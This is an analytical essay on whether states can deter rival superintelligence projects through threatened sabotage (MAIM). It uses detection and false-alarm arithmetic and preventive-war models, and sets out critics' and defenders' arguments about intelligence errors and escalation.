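| Detection | False alarms | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 0.26 × gain |
| 80% | 10% | 0.29 × gain |
| 80% | 40% | 0.5 × gain |
| 80% | 70% | 2 × gain |
| 50% | 10% | 1.25 × gain |

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish a rival that has complied. When they are rare the effect is small, and missing half the forbidden projects does much more damage. But once the false alarm rate approaches the detection rate, complying barely reduces the risk of attack, and if the two rates are equal, no threat can work. In Miller's data for 1957 and 1958, the detection rate was 78 percent and the false alarm rate was 72 percent, so the rival's loss from an attack would have to be nearly four times its gain from completing a forbidden project for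 the threat to deter it.

In practice, a state can detect more projects by raising alarms on weaker evidence. In the earlier invented example, the loss needed to deter cheating is 0.24 times the gain under the tighter threshold and 0.04 times under the looser one. By this formula, a state that attacks on weaker evidence deters cheating better, but under the looser threshold it would attack half of its innocent rivals. The formula leaves out that those rivals would presumably protect their sites or strike first.

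The risk of error also grows over time. If a service has a 10 percent chance each year of accusing an innocent rival, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With a 2 percent yearly rate, it is about 10 percent. To keep the five-year risk below 5 percent, the yearly rate would have to be about 1 percent.

These figures assume that errors in different years are independent. A service that misunderstands a rival may repeat the same mistake every year, which would lower the five-year risk but make the mistake harder to correct.

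### Models of preventive war

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model how one state's decision to invest in a weapon and another's decision to attack before it is ready depend on each other. If the second state can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the first from investing, and there is peace. If the second state might miss the investment, the first may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret. Knowing this, the second may attack without conclusive evidence.

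Let *k* be the cost of building the weapon, *V* the value of the shift in power that it would bring, *W* the total cost of a war to both sides, and *d* the chance of detection, as before. A state that is caught gets attacked and gains nothing from the weapon, so building pays only if (1 − *d*)*V* is greater than *k*. If it does pay, and *V* is greater than *W*, neither state can settle on a fixed policy. The first builds some of the time, and the second sometimes attacks although it has seen nothing. In Debs and Monteiro's equations, the chance of war is then

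1 − *k* / [*dW* + (1 − *d*)*V*]

The table uses invented values of 1 for *k* and *W* and 10 for *V*.

| Chance of detection | Chance that the first state builds | Chance of war | Share of wars against a state that wasn't building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 82% | 80% |
| 80% | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| 89% | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% or more | 0 | 0 | None |

The second state never detects a program that doesn't exist, so none of the mistaken wars in the table result from false alarms. It attacks because it knows it could have missed a program. The CIA reasoned similarly when it took years of searches that found nothing in Iraq as a sign that the weapons were well hidden.

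Better detection makes war less likely and mistaken war much rarer, but until the chance of detection reaches 90 percent, it also makes the first state more likely to build. As detection improves, the second state has more reason to trust a lack of evidence, so it attacks less often when it finds none. This makes secret building more tempting. Above 90 percent, the first state no longer benefits from building.

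The condition for peace is more informative than the exact percentages, because the percentages depend on invented values and governments don't literally choose between war and peace at random. The probability of detection has to be at least 1 − *k*/*V*, so if the weapon were worth 100 times its cost, the second state would have to detect 99 percent of programs. A state that expected superintelligence to bring it world dominance might well judge it to be worth that many times its cost.

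Debs and Monteiro's model gives the first state only one chance to build. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) allows repeated chances and assumes that everyone knows the program exists but not when it will succeed. A state then decides whether to go to war based on the shift in power it expects, which may never come, so it can attack a program that would have failed or leave alone one that is about to succeed. Bas and Coe think Truman did not use force to protect the American nuclear monopoly partly because he expected the Soviets to need much longer than they did. They also find that states are more likely to start a preventive war if they expect a war later anyway.

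*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) presents a later model in which one state watches another's program over time without seeing it clearly. If the two cannot agree on a deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Waiting makes sense because it postpones the war, and the program may stall in the meantime. But luck determines when the program advances and when the watching state finds out, so surprise weapons and mistaken wars can occur even if both states reason well.

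Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) reports that Bas and Coe examined 219 peacetime cases. A preventive attack followed in about 6 percent of the cases where intelligence put the weapon less than four years away, and in 1.9 percent of those where it was further off. States were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the weapon seemed close. The percentages represent about a dozen attacks at most, so the difference in actual attacks is uncertain. Still, a state that waits until a weapon seems imminent relies on an estimate of when it will be ready, and the CIA got that estimate badly wrong for the Soviet bomb.

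According to Chicago Policy Review, better monitoring can give a program an opportunity to succeed, because a state that sees the program has made little progress is less likely to attack.

Waiting would be harder with AI because the errors are large compared with the time available. If methods improve sixfold a year, underestimating a project's compute by half makes the project seem 4.6 months further from its goal than it is. A state that needed two months to prepare an attack and wanted to allow for this error would have to start preparing when the rival still seemed six to seven months from its goal. If the compute estimate turned out to be right, the state would have struck more than four months earlier than it needed to.

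### The dispute over MAIM

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) have mostly argued that states can't observe each other well enough, or that sabotage wouldn't achieve enough. In the AI Frontiers commentary, Jason Ross Arnold identifies four problems with observation. He thinks that chips, compute and datacenters are unreliable guides to progress, and that intelligence services should also follow new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. In the formulas above, relying on the wrong indicators both lowers *d* and raises *f*.

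Arnold doubts that espionage, inspections and preparations for a response could keep up if a breakthrough took days or less. He also expects the work to be spread across many places, since at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models. If China's intelligence service had a 2 percent chance each year of wrongly accusing each of twelve companies, and the errors were independent, it would have a 22 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 70 percent chance in five years.

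Arnold's fourth problem is that spying itself can provoke a rival, which may not accept it for the sake of stability. The Soviet Union and the United States tolerated some of each other's spying, but botched missions still caused dangerous crises. He also expects states to spread false information that makes them look less advanced, which would lead to more misses.

He fears that these uncertainties would push each side to attack first because it expected the other to do so. This expectation lowers the threshold for striking, because a state that thinks holding back will probably bring an attack anyway has less to lose from a mistaken attack of its own. Halving *C*_false in the earlier example lowers the threshold from 9 percent to under 5, below the state's prior. Bas and Coe's finding about states that expect a later war supports the same conclusion.

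In the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether a credible threat would deter anyone. They argue, as quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that a state that halts its own AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the formula for compliance, *L* then covers only what the state spent on the project and any damage beyond the project itself. If *L* is a tenth of the possible gain and the false alarm rate is 10 percent, the threat works only if the other side detects at least 92 percent of forbidden projects.

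MIRI has similar doubts about what sabotage can do. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier copy, and they could probably stop a worm like Stuxnet before it reached most of their chips. In the war games that MIRI's David Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed their AI development but never stopped it. Players in a game may not behave as governments would, and Abecassis admits he has seen only a few games. But if sabotage usually only delays AI development, the share *s* of harm it prevents could be small, in which case a state would need much stronger evidence to justify sabotage.

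Hendrycks and colleagues expected the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in datacenters. Rivals could monitor such limits more easily, since they would no longer have to work out what a large datacenter was for. But states would also have to give up many harmless uses of AI.

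### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause mistaken attacks, but think states would face these pressures whether or not anyone proposed a deterrence policy. That is a fair point against critics who compare MAIM with a world where nobody would think of attacking. But a government that has publicly promised to attack loses credibility if it holds back because the evidence is doubtful, so the policy could still add to the danger.

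To reduce that danger, they propose escalating gradually. Tampering with a training run does less harm than a missile strike if the suspicion is wrong, so a state can justify it on weaker evidence. Suppose the harm is 100 for missing a forbidden project, 5 for tampering with an innocent one and 150 for bombing an innocent one. By the simpler formula, which ignores the limits of sabotage, the thresholds are about 5 percent for tampering and 60 percent for bombing. One alarm, correct 47 percent of the time, would justify tampering but not bombing. If a second source with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance of a forbidden project would rise to 88 percent.

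This is probably the best argument for MAIM's proposals, but it depends on the second source being independent. Two foreign services that relied on the same informant, as may have happened over Iraq, would count as one source. The tampering could also make the evidence harder to interpret, as American sabotage may have done with North Korea's failed missile tests.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. Continuing talks could make the lines clearer. But both sides would recognise an attack on a power grid, whereas AI companies approach automated research gradually. A state that misjudged where the line was could be attacked while it thought it was complying,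 so a vague red line would affect it in the same way as a higher false alarm rate.

They expect AI systems doing fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. If that is right, Arnold's worry about breakthroughs within days matters much less. But rivals can use that time only if they notice when the automated research begins.

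They argue that even if a determined state ignored the threat, sabotage would still force it to spend resources on protecting its datacenters. If it did so while refusing inspections, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This inference is weak because an innocent state that feared a mistaken attack would have the same reason to protect its datacenters, and might refuse inspectors who could help an attacker choose targets.

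Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could uphold deterrence only by threatening missile strikes. A state might then strike a datacenter because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system there, and risk a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't conclude that states should reject deterrence, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater.

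### Relying less on the threat

Another approach is to make mistakes less harmful. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less.

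If a state could also withstand a rival's getting ahead, *C*_miss would fall. If it fell until a miss was no worse than a mistaken attack, the threshold for striking would rise to 50 percent, and an alarm that was correct 47 percent of the time would no longer justify a strike. Intelligence could then be much less accurate without causing a war. But if a rival could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, resilience would not lower *C*_miss by much.

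Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which relies on projects staying visible and vulnerable. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, says that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to adopt the strongest level of security. Weaker security would let China see more of what American companies were doing and sabotage a project without bombing it. An American government would find that hard to accept, since the same weaknesses would let China steal the models.

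Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, but using 80 percent for each step would give 51 percent. The estimate also doesn't measure how accurate China's intelligence would be, because it would count an attack on harmless datacenters as successful sabotage if the attack delayed American AI by six months.
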